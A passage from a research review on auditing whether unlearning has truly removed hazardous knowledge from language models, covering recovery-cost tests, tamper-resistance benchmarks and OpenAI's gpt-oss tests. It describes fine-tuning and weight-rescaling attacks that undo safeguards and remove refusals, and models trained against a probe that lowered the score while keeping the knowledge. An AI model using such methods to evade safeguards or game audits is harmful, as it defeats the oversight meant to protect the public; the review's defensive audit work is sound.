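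In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, the locked model needed at least 6.4 times as much computation as the original to reach the same loss on Wikipedia text. It needed about 4.8 times as much text, and recomputing intermediate results accounted for the rest of the increase. An attacker could convert the deep stacks back into ordinary layers, but this took about as much computation as building the lock. The locked model also did slightly worse than the original on most general benchmarks.

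If a developer applied this lock to a model C, C's recovery cost would rise even though its weights held the same knowledge as before. The auditor can correct for this by also locking the never-trained reference. In the earlier virology example, a defence that made the unlearned model 40 times slower to train raised its ratio from 0.005 to 0.2. If the same defence also makes the reference 40 times slower to train, the ratio returns to 2,000 / 400,000 = 0.005.

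The comparison with the locked reference measures what the weights still contribute. The comparison with the unlocked reference measures how much protection the public gets, because an attacker could start from a different, unlocked model. Google DeepMind's standard concerns protection, so a lock counts as an improvement under it. An auditor who wants to know whether the knowledge is gone needs to compare two models with the same lock.

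Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to classify news, and then used unlearning to remove two of the four topics. The unlearned model took about 252 updates to reach their threshold on those two topics, while a control that never went through the news training took about 75. By the usual reading, the unlearned model had kept nothing useful, since it relearned the topics more slowly than the control learned them.

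They then rescaled the attention weights of one unlearned model with α = 32. Its recovery time fell from 280 updates to 25, though its outputs and internal activations stayed the same. The ratio of its recovery time to the control's fell from 3.7 to 0.33, which would normally suggest hidden knowledge. But they did not rescale the control, which might have sped up as much. The control was also much worse at the two topics the unlearned model was supposed to keep, so it was not a close match.

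A fairer comparison would give the attacker the same budget for each model, including the budget for trying scalings and learning rates, and compare the best results. Neither the BERT-Tiny experiment nor the one on *Deep Ignorance* did this. Using the same α for both models doesn't ensure equal treatment, because their weights differ and a value that speeds up recovery in one may slow it in the other.

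### Locks with a secret key

Measuring recovery cost by the least costly attack assumes that everyone can use that attack. Some locks depend on a secret, so their recovery cost varies with what the attacker knows. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights and understands the method but lacks any private information it relies on. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

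*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a lock of this kind. The developer chooses a secret subset of the weights, called a mask, before training. Someone with the mask can fine-tune that subset alone. In tests on GPT-2 and TinyLlama, ordinary fine-tuning without the mask gave substantially worse results than it did on unprotected models. Sakamoto and colleagues are sceptical because scores on some tasks were close to chance with or without the lock, and because an attacker might be able to work out the mask from the sizes of the weights.

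In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the secret key consists of some of the model's most important weights, which the developer withholds. Key holders could fine-tune these models as effectively as unprotected ones, while accuracy without the key fell to near chance. The paper leaves extending the method to large language models for later work.

The auditor can't report a single recovery cost for a model with such a lock. The developer's staff, who have the key, might recover the knowledge in a few minutes, while a stranger might need months of computing. An attacker who steals the key can recover it as quickly as the staff, even though the published weights haven't changed.

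The information an attacker can get from a weight can also depend on whether they have a key. Suppose the developer of the one-weight model flips a coin and reverses the weight's sign if it lands heads. Someone who saw the coin can still read the label from the weight with certainty, but for anyone else the sign is equally likely to be plus or minus whatever the label was, so the weight contains no information about it. By Deeb and Roger's criterion, the published weight has lost the label, and no attack on that weight alone can do better than guess. As with the encrypted drive, this protection fails if anyone kept the key, which here is a record of the coin toss.

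## How far recovery tests can be trusted

Recovery cost is the cost of the cheapest attack that works, but an auditor can run only a few of the possible attacks. Suppose two attacks fail within the auditor's budget and a third restores the knowledge in 2,000 steps. The recovery cost is then at most 2,000 steps, and an attack that nobody tried might need only 50. If T is the set of attacks the auditor tries and F is the whole attack family, then

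min cost over T ≥ min cost over F = C(θ).

Adding an attack to T can lower the measured recovery cost but never raise it. If every attack fails, the auditor has no upper limit on that cost and has learned only that those attacks failed with the settings used.

A recovery test is also a finite set of output tests. An auditor who applies k attacks and asks each modified model m questions collects k × m answers. A developer who knows the attacks in advance can prepare the model for them. SpecDef, for example, blocks ordinary fine-tuning, but an attacker can get around it by first splitting the altered matrices.

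There are many possible attacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps, training algorithm and data. Trying every combination of ten values for each would take 10,000 training runs. Attackers can also delete some weights, merge the model with another or store its weights with fewer digits. Casper and colleagues know of no work that tests tamper-resistant methods against adversaries who use these other changes.

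*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists ways researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge. These include fine-tuning on harmless data or on similar facts, quantization, and soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that an attacker tunes and feeds to the model in place of words. In one study, a single fine-tuning step was enough to recover the knowledge.

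### How much the choice of attack matters

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then ran five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and four of the methods, with the best result from each kind of attack. The last column gives a score from 0 to 1 for long written answers.

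| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking held the model close to chance when it was tested with prompts, but fine-tuning recovered most of the knowledge, so an auditor who tried only prompts would have missed it. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art methods. The attackers trained on biology papers, so the model may have learned something new. But 16 steps could hardly have taught it the whole subject, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted thousands of steps on such papers.

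TAR looks like the exception, but it had also severely damaged the model's ability to write. A low score after an attack may mean either that the knowledge is hard to recover or that the model has lost most of its abilities.

Settings within one type of attack matter too. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, for instance, relearned several times faster at a higher learning rate.

Auditors with small budgets may be able to predict the results of many attacks by running a few well-chosen ones. In experiments by Che and colleagues, three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how well 11 attacks worked, and attacks with similar algorithms tended to succeed on the same models. But the analysis covers only existing attacks, and a new kind might not follow the pattern.

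### Claims that shrink under outside testing

Casper and colleagues compared developers' reports on their own defences with other researchers' findings. Developers often report that a model withstands adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers ran tests, the best defences lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many leading methods were undone within dozens of steps.

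*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a fall from thousands of steps to several hundred. But the original comparison is between a number of examples and a number of steps, and one step usually processes several examples. With 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, so part of the apparent fall could come from the change of unit.

The claim made for a safeguard can weaken even when no one has reported a false result, as happened with TAR. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand the attacks the paper considered. When Hossain and colleagues attacked the released model, TAR reduced the worst harm they could produce, but the model scored only 18 percent on a general knowledge exam, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended version. The loss was partly due to answers in the wrong format,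 but correcting for this raised the score only to 24 percent.

Developers have to choose their attacks while they are still building the defence, but an outside tester can pick an attack that suits the finished defence. The 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues report for filtering also come from the developers' own tests.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, released in February 2026, to make such tests comparable. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences. The models had up to about eight billion weights. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. A grader scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's exam score by no more than a tenth.

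Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective attack overall, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests phrased as jailbreaks, produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. An auditor who ran only this attack would have underestimated the danger of the other seven.

The limit on lost ability also keeps the search from favouring models that would be of little use to an attacker. Without it, the search favoured a version of Qwen3-8B that complied with harmful requests but whose exam score had fallen from 59 to 18 percent. Small models refuse harmful requests about as rarely as large ones, but they can seem resistant because their harmful replies are vague.

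In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues adjusted the settings of two defences to resist a weakened attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used training data that was only 2 percent harmful. With one of the defences, Booster, the harm score of Qwen3-8B after this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07, so the defence would have looked nearly complete if they had tested nothing else. But after the full-strength attack, every adjusted model scored at least 0.82.

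TamperBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they have lost knowledge. A model that refuses usually still knows the answer, so an attack should overcome its refusal quickly. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how long removed knowledge stays removed under attack, though its results on attack settings probably also apply to knowledge removal.

### Training a model to relearn slowly

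If slow relearning is a sign of forgetting, a developer might train for it directly. In April 2026, Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, proposed this for image models. Their measure adds up, over the steps of a relearning attack, how far the model's error on the forgotten data is above the lowest error it can reach. If the errors are 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.1 is the lowest possible, the delay is

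0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.3.

For a simple class of models that the attacker trains by plain gradient descent, they prove that

delay ≤ κ · (L(θ) − L*),

where L(θ) is the unlearned model's loss on the forgotten data and L* is the lowest possible loss. The *condition number* κ compares the steepest curvature of the loss with the flattest. When it is large, steps small enough for the steep directions make slow progress along the flat ones.

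Their method is meant to increase both factors. It applies gradient ascent to the forgotten data and repeatedly mixes random noise into the weights, while training on the retained data to keep the model useful. But raising an upper limit on the delay doesn't necessarily lengthen the delay. Neither factor measures knowledge, since a developer can raise the loss by making the right answer improbable and change the curvature by rescaling weights.

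The method worked as intended on image classifiers. The models relearned slowly and otherwise behaved much like retrained ones. The ranking of methods also stayed roughly the same at three step sizes. Tran and Woo then applied the method to an image generator to remove nudity, adding their two components to existing unlearning methods. This time the relearning attack used Adam instead of plain gradient descent. The share of nude images fell from 41 to 33 percent with one base method and from 50 to 25 percent with the other. But the relearning delay also fell, by about 4 and 5 percent, so the generators relearned slightly faster than without the additions.

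Tran and Woo attribute this reversal to Adam. But the model and the task also changed, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. It does show that a gain in recovery time under one attack may not carry over to another setting.

### Training against a forecast of recovery

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested *J-Access*, a measure that forecasts recovery without running an attack. *J-Access* checks a language model's middle layers for traces of a forgotten fact. It takes the activations there, estimates what the later layers would turn them into, and tests whether a forgotten author's name is among the ten top-ranked tokens. Only questions where the model's answer doesn't reveal the name are counted. A score of 0 matches the never-trained reference and 1 matches the original model.

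They measured 398 publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The median score was 0.69, so the typical model had moved less than a third of the way to the reference. They then attacked a subset of these models by fine-tuning them on some of the forgotten authors and testing them on others. They ran the same attack on the reference and subtracted its gains.

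Models with higher scores before the attack recovered more answers (rank correlation +0.35) and needed fewer steps (−0.70). Comparing only models from the same unlearning method gave a correlation of +0.45 with the number of answers recovered. Adding a check for words from the answers to the score gave a correlation of +0.71.

These correlations are useful for comparing models, but the score's correlation with recovered answers was only +0.18 among models that had passed a test of their outputs. Those are the models for which an auditor would most need a forecast. The score also predicted which individual facts would return little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

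Song and colleagues next changed the unlearning process to penalize high J-Access. They trained three models at each of three penalty weights, then attacked them. The table compares the results with those for models from ordinary gradient-based unlearning. The depth score comes from a separate test that transplants activations between models, and higher values suggest deeper deletion.

| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Share of answers revived |
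|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.283 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.347 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.387 |
| Gradient-based, deep deletion | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| Gradient-based, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.800 |

The gradient-based models, which were not trained on J-Access, recovered little knowledge when their J-Access scores were low. Penalizing J-Access during training lowered the score, but the models recovered more answers and their depth scores barely changed. Song and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to lower the score while keeping the knowledge, and they recommend against training on such measures unless other tests confirm that the knowledge is gone.

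Song and colleagues reduced an internal measurement that had previously predicted recovery cost, so their result is evidence about the predictor, not about recovery cost itself. Tran and Woo targeted recovery cost directly, but under one kind of attack. Training against real attacks could still make recovery harder, and each kind of attack it defeats is one fewer for the public to worry about. But a model's resistance to an attack it was trained against is weak evidence about other attacks, so auditors learn most from attacks the developer didn't use.

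### A guarantee for a whole class of attacks

A mathematical proof could cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attempts one for language models. It uses the *margin*, the log of the right token's probability minus the log of the most probable wrong token's. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the margin is ln 3, or about 1.1. Δ is the unlearned model's average margin on the forgotten answers minus the reference model's.

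They tested 14 unlearning methods on models of three sizes, and Δ was above zero in 41 of the 42 combinations. Fine-tuning on just 20 forgotten examples then recovered a good deal of the rest. Their own method, Margin Calibration, continues the unlearning until the margin is well below the reference's, to leave the attacker more ground to cover. They prove that after N attack steps

Δ_N ≤ Δ_0 + N · g + c,

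where g is the most that any permitted step can raise the margin and c is a small correction, below 0.1 in their setting. On the smallest model the average starting value was −30.8. If g were 0.1, no permitted attack of 200 steps could bring Δ above −10.7. After about 307 steps, the formula would no longer guarantee that Δ stays below zero.

The guarantee covers any attacker who takes small enough steps and keeps the weights within a set region, whatever data or algorithm they use. This is consistent with Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that a certificate of slow recovery must constrain how attacks proceed as well as limit the information in the weights. But an attacker who first rescales the weights could move them much further in a single step than the guarantee allows.

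The value of g also depends on the steepest gradient anywhere in the region, which nobody can find by checking a few points. In measured attacks, the bound was 10 to 100 times looser than necessary. Yin and colleagues rely mainly on experiments to show that the method works. After the 20-example attack, the average overlap with the right answers on held-out questions fell from 0.41 to 0.18. The models' usefulness on retained material also fell, from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

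Even a tight bound would not show that the knowledge had been removed. The method makes the right answers much less probable than they are in a model that never learned them, which may be a sign of suppression. The guarantee concerns an average margin, so one patient's record could become recoverable while the average stayed low.

### Whether the two kinds of test are on a par

Output tests and recovery tests are both finite, and a model that retains the knowledge can pass either. But with no limit on either test, a recovery test would find knowledge that an output test could miss. An auditor who asked model C every possible question might get exactly the answers that the never-trained reference gives, because a weight of zero connects C's hidden knowledge to its output. Running every possible attack would eventually change that zero to a one and recover facts that nobody had supplied during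 the attack.

More spending helps a recovery test in a way that it can't help an output test, as long as the money goes toward different attacks. Running a stuck attack for longer may achieve nothing.

An advantage of output tests is that an auditor can use them to estimate the remaining risk in ordinary use, for example after 10,000 randomly sampled questions produce no bad replies. There is no comparable population of attacks to sample from, because attackers choose whichever works best. Ten failed attacks don't justify the claim that 95 percent of attacks will fail, and even if that claim were true, it would be little comfort if the other 5 percent were easy to find.

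For a model whose weights are public, the recovery test still comes closer to the actual threat. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer who plans to release weights has to assess the variants other people could make from the model, as well as the model itself. A recovery test covers some of those variants and estimates what they cost to make. That cost can be low even when a defence seems strong. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting suitable data could cost more.

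Recovery tests can also help with models that people use only through a developer's service. For all eight methods that Che and colleagues tested, the best attack on the model recovered more than the best prompt did. They suggest using attacks on the weights as a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve. The estimate may be far too cautious, though. For circuit breaking, the estimate was 66 percent, while the best prompt reached 28 percent, and attackers may never reach the higher figure if the developer keeps the weights secure.

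Looking inside the model doesn't prove that knowledge has been removed either. Ataee and Triantafillou measure how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the loss to each weight on the forgotten text. For three of the methods they applied to Llama-3.1-8B, the change on hazardous text was below 0.1 percent, which suggests that those methods barely affected the knowledge. Other methods caused much larger changes, but Ataee and Triantafillou caution that even a large change doesn't prove removal, because the model may have reorganised the knowledge or suffered unrelated damage.

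## What an audit of removal should require

Outputs, recovery cost and training records each matter for a different kind of harm, and the possible harms depend mostly on what access people have to the model. An auditor can therefore decide which evidence to ask for based on the access the developer plans to offer.

| Planned access | What the developer should have to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
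| Queries only | Replies rarely reveal the target knowledge, even to people who search for it | A statistical bound from sampled prompts, plus adversarial querying |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Customers gain little by starting from this model instead of the never-trained reference | Recovery attacks through the service, on both models |
| Released weights | The same, for anyone who holds the weights | Recovery attacks of every practical kind, on both models |

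If someone complains that a developer used her data without permission, the auditor needs the training record, even with full access to the model, because tests of the model can't settle that complaint.

### Services that people can only query

For a query-only service, the auditor first samples prompts like those of ordinary users to estimate an upper bound on the rate of bad replies. The auditor then uses adversarial prompts to account for people who look for a weakness. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) proposes three levels of testing. The first uses the original benchmark questions. The second tests the same facts in other wordings, languages, scripts or media. The third uses crafted prompts, further training or other attacks to try to recover the facts.

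Translation alone can change a test's result. In one example, an unlearning method removed facts about TOFU's invented authors from Llama 3 in English. The model then passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script.

The auditor also needs more than one kind of test. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes a planted secret that none of the practical audits flagged, although a single prompt recovered it word for word. The membership audits all flagged another planted text, but the paper's extraction attacks could not recover it.

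After adversarial querying, the auditor can report how long the testers worked, which methods they used and the most information they extracted, but not a failure rate. These results apply to one version of the model and are valid only while its weights stay secret, so they should lapse if the developer updates the model or loses control of the weights.

### Fine-tuning services and released weights

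A fine-tuning service limits which attacks are possible. It may reject some training files, limit their size or offer only one training method. The auditor should attack through the interface customers use and try to disguise harmful training data, since Casper and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem. The auditor also needs to fine-tune the reference model under the same limits.

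Released weights have no such limits, and the developer can't recall them, so the auditor has to finish the attacks before release. The following example uses invented numbers to explain the rest of the method.

Suppose a developer wants to release the weights of models A, B and C and says that none of them contains knowledge of certain virology procedures. Model A was never trained on the material, B was trained on it but lost it, and C still has it but suppresses it. The developer has also rescaled C's weights so that ordinary fine-tuning works slowly. The auditor doesn't know any of this at first.

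The auditor writes 600 four-choice questions on separate facts from the removed material, with options that give no hint of the answer. The original model gets 88 percent right, while A, B and C each score about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. A, B and C also give no bad replies to a sample of 10,000 ordinary prompts or during two weeks of adversarial querying. If the developer were offering only a query service, the auditor could stop here and report the same result for all three.

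### Checking the tests first

The auditor next needs reference models trained without the virology material. In this example, the models are small enough for the developer to train three references under the auditor's supervision, each with a different random seed. The auditor runs every test on these references before judging A, B and C.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, show why this step matters. They fine-tuned two small language models on known records, then repeated the fine-tuning without the records to be forgotten. A common test compares the forgotten records with records the model supposedly never saw, and treats an AUROC near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. On one benchmark, the retrained models scored 0.12 and 0.26, so even exact retraining would have failed the test.

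The likely cause was a poor comparison group. The base model's pretraining data probably included the forgotten records but not the benchmark's "unseen" ones. For one of the two models, Gulati and Wunder replaced the "unseen" records with unused records from the same pool as the forgotten ones, and the retrained model's score rose to 0.52.

They also repeat the original fine-tuning with new randomness and apply a routine update, to see how much a model changes when nothing has been deleted. An auditor who skipped these controls might mistake ordinary drift for unlearning.

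A reference shows whether a test wrongly rejects a model that lacks the knowledge. To find out whether the test wrongly accepts a model that has the knowledge, the auditor needs a model known to contain hidden knowledge, like those in Kaleem's calibration. In the example, the auditor takes the original model, suppresses its virology knowledge and rescales its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on some of the facts then raises the model's score on the rest to only 29 percent, which is within the range of chance for 200 questions. The auditor therefore learns that this attack is too weak before using it on the submitted models.

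An audit can also compare a model's activations before and after unlearning, as Zhou and colleagues propose. Their method rejected more than 99 percent of the image classifiers they had disguised only at the output.

### Attacking every model in the same way

The auditor now writes down an attack family and a budget. The family has 40 combinations of method and settings, including rescaling the weights before fine-tuning, and each run may take up to 12,000 steps. All the models, including the references, get the same 40 attempts, so that none looks worse just because the auditor attacked it harder. The auditor may try new attacks later, but should report them separately and run them on the references too.

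The auditor divides the 600 facts into three groups of 200. The attacker trains on the first group, the second is used to choose the best of the 40 combinations, and the third is used for the final score. Without the second group, luck would inflate the result. If 40 models only guessed, the highest score on 200 questions would be about 32 percent on average.

In a separate test, the attacker trains each model on the removed virology papers, and the auditor counts how many training steps each model takes to answer 60 percent of the questions correctly.

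| Model | Before any attack | Held-out facts, ordinary fine-tuning | Held-out facts, best attack | Steps to 60% with the papers, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (median of three) | 26% | 27% | 27% | 10,000 |
| Suppressed by the auditor | 24% | 29% | 78% | 220 |
| A | 27% | 26% | 28% | 9,700 |
| B | 25% | 28% | 27% | 8,700 |
| C | 26% | 30% | 74% | 250 |

Only the best attack reveals that Model C retained the knowledge. Under that attack, C outputs facts that the attacker never supplied, so its weights must have held them. Its ratio of recovery costs is 250 / 10,000 = 0.025. If the audit had used only ordinary fine-tuning, C would have looked much like A and B.

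### Reporting a curve

A single pass mark can hide how much an attacker could recover with more training. Under the best attack, C scores 31 percent on the held-out facts after 50 steps, 47 percent after 200, 70 percent after 1,000 and 74 percent after 12,000. C would therefore have passed a rule that required less than 35 percent after 50 steps. If the auditor publishes the whole curve next to the reference's, an official can see how much the attackers they are worried about could recover. The curve should also show how much money and data recovery takes, because a step costs much more on a large model than on a small one.

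Strict rules can also reject sound models. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator who declares a developer non-compliant if its model fails any one of several independent tests. If each test wrongly fails a sound model 5 percent of the time, a regulator who runs 20 of them will reject 64 percent of sound models (1 − 0.95^20).

The audit should also measure general ability alongside the curve. Gulati and Wunder found that models could pass a membership test even when they had become much worse at predicting the text they were supposed to retain. Their own audit requires each model to pass tests of membership, of whether the change was specific to the forgotten records, and of usefulness. They tested versions of three common unlearning methods, and none passed all three tests on the benchmark where the membership test worked.

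### What to keep secret

A developer who knew the 600 questions in advance could remove the facts they test and leave thousands of others. The auditor should therefore write the questions after receiving the weights, or at least keep them from the developer until then. Some of the attacks should also be kept from the developer until then, because a developer can prepare a model for the attacks it expects. The auditor can still fix the attack family in advance without publishing it, by depositing a sealed copy with a third party.

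Lin and colleagues model a developer that weighs the accuracy it loses through thorough unlearning against the risk of a fine. They prove that a regulator gets more for its money by announcing in advance how intensively it will inspect, because the developer then adjusts to that commitment. In their experiments, the developer was better off too. This result supports publishing the inspection policy, but it doesn't apply to the individual test questions.

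### What the training record adds

A and B look similar on the tests so far. The training record shows that the developer filtered the virology papers out of A's data but trained B on them before unlearning. That difference matters if someone objects to any use of the papers.

The training record also improves the other tests. An auditor who searches the retained training data might find a dozen of the 600 facts in ordinary textbooks, and can drop them because a model never trained on the removed material might know them too. From a log of C's final training stages, the auditor would learn about the rescaling and know to try undoing it.

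A developer can forge parts of a training record, so the auditor should use both the record and the attacks. Cryptographic proofs of the whole training process would be harder to fake, but Casper and colleagues say they currently require too much computation for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data.

### Permission to say "cannot certify"

Model B's result shows why an auditor needs a third verdict. It produced no held-out facts, but it relearned the material in 8,700 steps, while the three references took 9,200, 10,000 and 11,100. The difference could mean that something useful to an attacker survived, or it could be chance. If B were equivalent to the references, it would have a one in four chance of being the fastest. The auditor would need 19 references to reduce that chance to one in twenty.

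The auditor should therefore report that B showed no sign of retained facts, but that three references are too few to certify its relearning cost. An honest developer will not welcome this verdict, since B has in fact lost the knowledge, but can then decide whether to pay for more references. Gulati and Wunder use a similar rule when they run an unlearning method with several random seeds. The method passes if every run passes and fails if every run fails. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

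Even A's certificate has to be limited, because an untried attack might do better. The auditor can say that A offered no measurable advantage over the references within the stated attack family and budget, but not that the knowledge is gone.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) bases a statistical test on this asymmetry. The audit runs an unlearning method many times. Each run randomly chooses which batches of data the model trains on and then unlearns, and which it never sees. The auditor then examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it was trained on.

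In the simplest case there are two batches and the model trains on one of them. If the auditor picks the right one 90 percent of the time over a very large number of runs, then the parameter ε in the definition of certified removal must satisfy

ε ≥ ½ · ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.1,

taking δ as zero. A developer who had promised ε = 0.1 would stand refuted. If the auditor does no better than chance, however, the promise is merely unrefuted, since a cleverer auditor might do better. On image and text data, methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds on ε, while the bounds for methods without one often exceeded 50. The need for repeated training makes this approach expensive for large language models.

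### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the best-documented test of this kind on a major open-weight release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

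They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it text to imitate. One stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. To make it better at biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on material that included the WMDP questions and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

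After this training, gpt-oss did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model with a browser. Without hints, it completed no attacks in simulated computer networks. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its high-risk threshold, and Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

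The test has several features of a sound audit, including a stated attacker budget, strong attacks and some outside involvement. But OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become, not whether it had lost any knowledge. It therefore compared gpt-oss with other available models instead of a model never trained on the knowledge in question, and it didn't fine-tune the rival models in the same way. Such comparisons show how much a release adds to what attackers already have. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could each add little but together reach a dangerous level, so developers also have to consider the absolute risk.

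One experiment by Wallace and colleagues bears on removal. OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have removed little. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they acknowledge that they never trained it on the filtered documents, which might have raised its scores further. An audit of removal would have to include training the model on those documents.

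### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They reviewed the documentation of ten language model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. They also found no reports of tampering tests in the documentation of several image and video generators often used for deepfakes.

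Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may run tests without publishing them. Their download figures are from October 2025, so the survey doesn't show whether developers of later models have become more open. For the models it covers, outsiders usually had no published evidence for estimating a recovery cost, let alone comparing it with a reference's.

### References, access and dangerous test material

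The most serious practical objection is that, for a frontier model, training a reference model without the target material could cost about as much as the original, and a developer who had paid for it could release it instead. Gulati and Wunder reply that an auditor needs a limited set of retrained models to validate the tests, not a new one for every deletion request. That works well for fine-tuning, which is cheap to repeat, but their experiments don't cover knowledge from pretraining.

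For a large model, the auditor will probably have to accept a substitute for retraining and state which one was used. One option is to train pairs of smaller models, one with the material and one without, apply the developer's unlearning method to the model trained with it, and check whether the ratio of recovery costs stays stable as the models get larger. This assumes that the trend continues up to full size. Another option is to compare the forgotten facts with similar ones that the model never learned, but this sets the wrong target when retained material implies some of the forgotten facts. Gulati and Wunder accept that an audit without even a representative set of retrained models provides weaker evidence.

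The attacks are cheaper. The hypothetical audit has seven models, 40 combinations of settings and two tests, for a total of 560 runs. At $50 each, these would cost $28,000. Larger models would cost more to attack, but their developers would also have larger budgets.

Auditors also need the weights before release, which may make developers worry about theft. Auditors can work on the developer's computers, as long as the developer can't see the secret questions or interfere with the runs. Auditors may also lack legal protection. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

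Testing for hazardous knowledge is itself hazardous, because the auditor needs accurate questions about dangerous procedures and a successful attack produces a model that can answer them. OpenAI published only a high-level description of its attacks on gpt-oss and did not release the fine-tuned weights. An auditor could likewise run the most sensitive tests in a secure facility, publish scores without the questions, and delete the attacked models. Harmless stand-ins such as WMDP reduce the danger, but once a developer has trained a model on those questions, as OpenAI did in its attack, they can no longer serve as held-out facts for that model.

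### What an audit can reveal about other people's data

An audit meant to protect one person's privacy can harm someone else's. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers a developer who may do only part of the promised unlearning and an auditor who follows the rules but may try to learn more than the audit requires. The auditor sends queries to check whether the developer completed the unlearning, but the replies can also show whether a particular record is among the data the model was supposed to keep.

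This happens because similar records push a model's weights in similar directions. If the auditor can detect a leftover push from the forgotten records, they can also detect some of the push from a retained record that resembles them. Let α be the chance of accepting incomplete unlearning, α′ the chance of rejecting complete unlearning, and β the auditor's advantage over guessing about the retained record. For convex models with a large training set and a fixed number of queries, Tang and colleagues prove that approximately

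β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′),

where κ is larger the more closely the retained record's effect on the model lines up with that of the forgotten ones. An auditor who is wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction, with κ = 0.2, has an advantage of at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The only way to bring this lower limit down to zero is to use an audit that can't tell complete from incomplete unlearning.

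The theorem covers auditors who only send queries and don't already know which retained records to avoid exposing. In the experiments, most records had a κ close to zero, but a few were much more exposed. Forgetting more records at once lowered κ, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, though Tang and colleagues saw the same tension in those they tested.

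The need for privacy depends on the data. If the retained records are patients' files, the auditor should have a legal duty of confidentiality and should publish only the verdict. If they are published virology papers, few people will mind if the auditor learns that a model was trained on them.

An auditor who holds the model from before and after unlearning may also be able to tell which records the developer deleted. Gulati and Wunder point out that a test that looks accurate in a balanced experiment can be much less useful when deletions are rare. Suppose it catches 80 percent of deleted records and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. With one deleted record for every 100 others, only

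0.8 / (0.8 + 100 × 0.05) ≈ 14 percent

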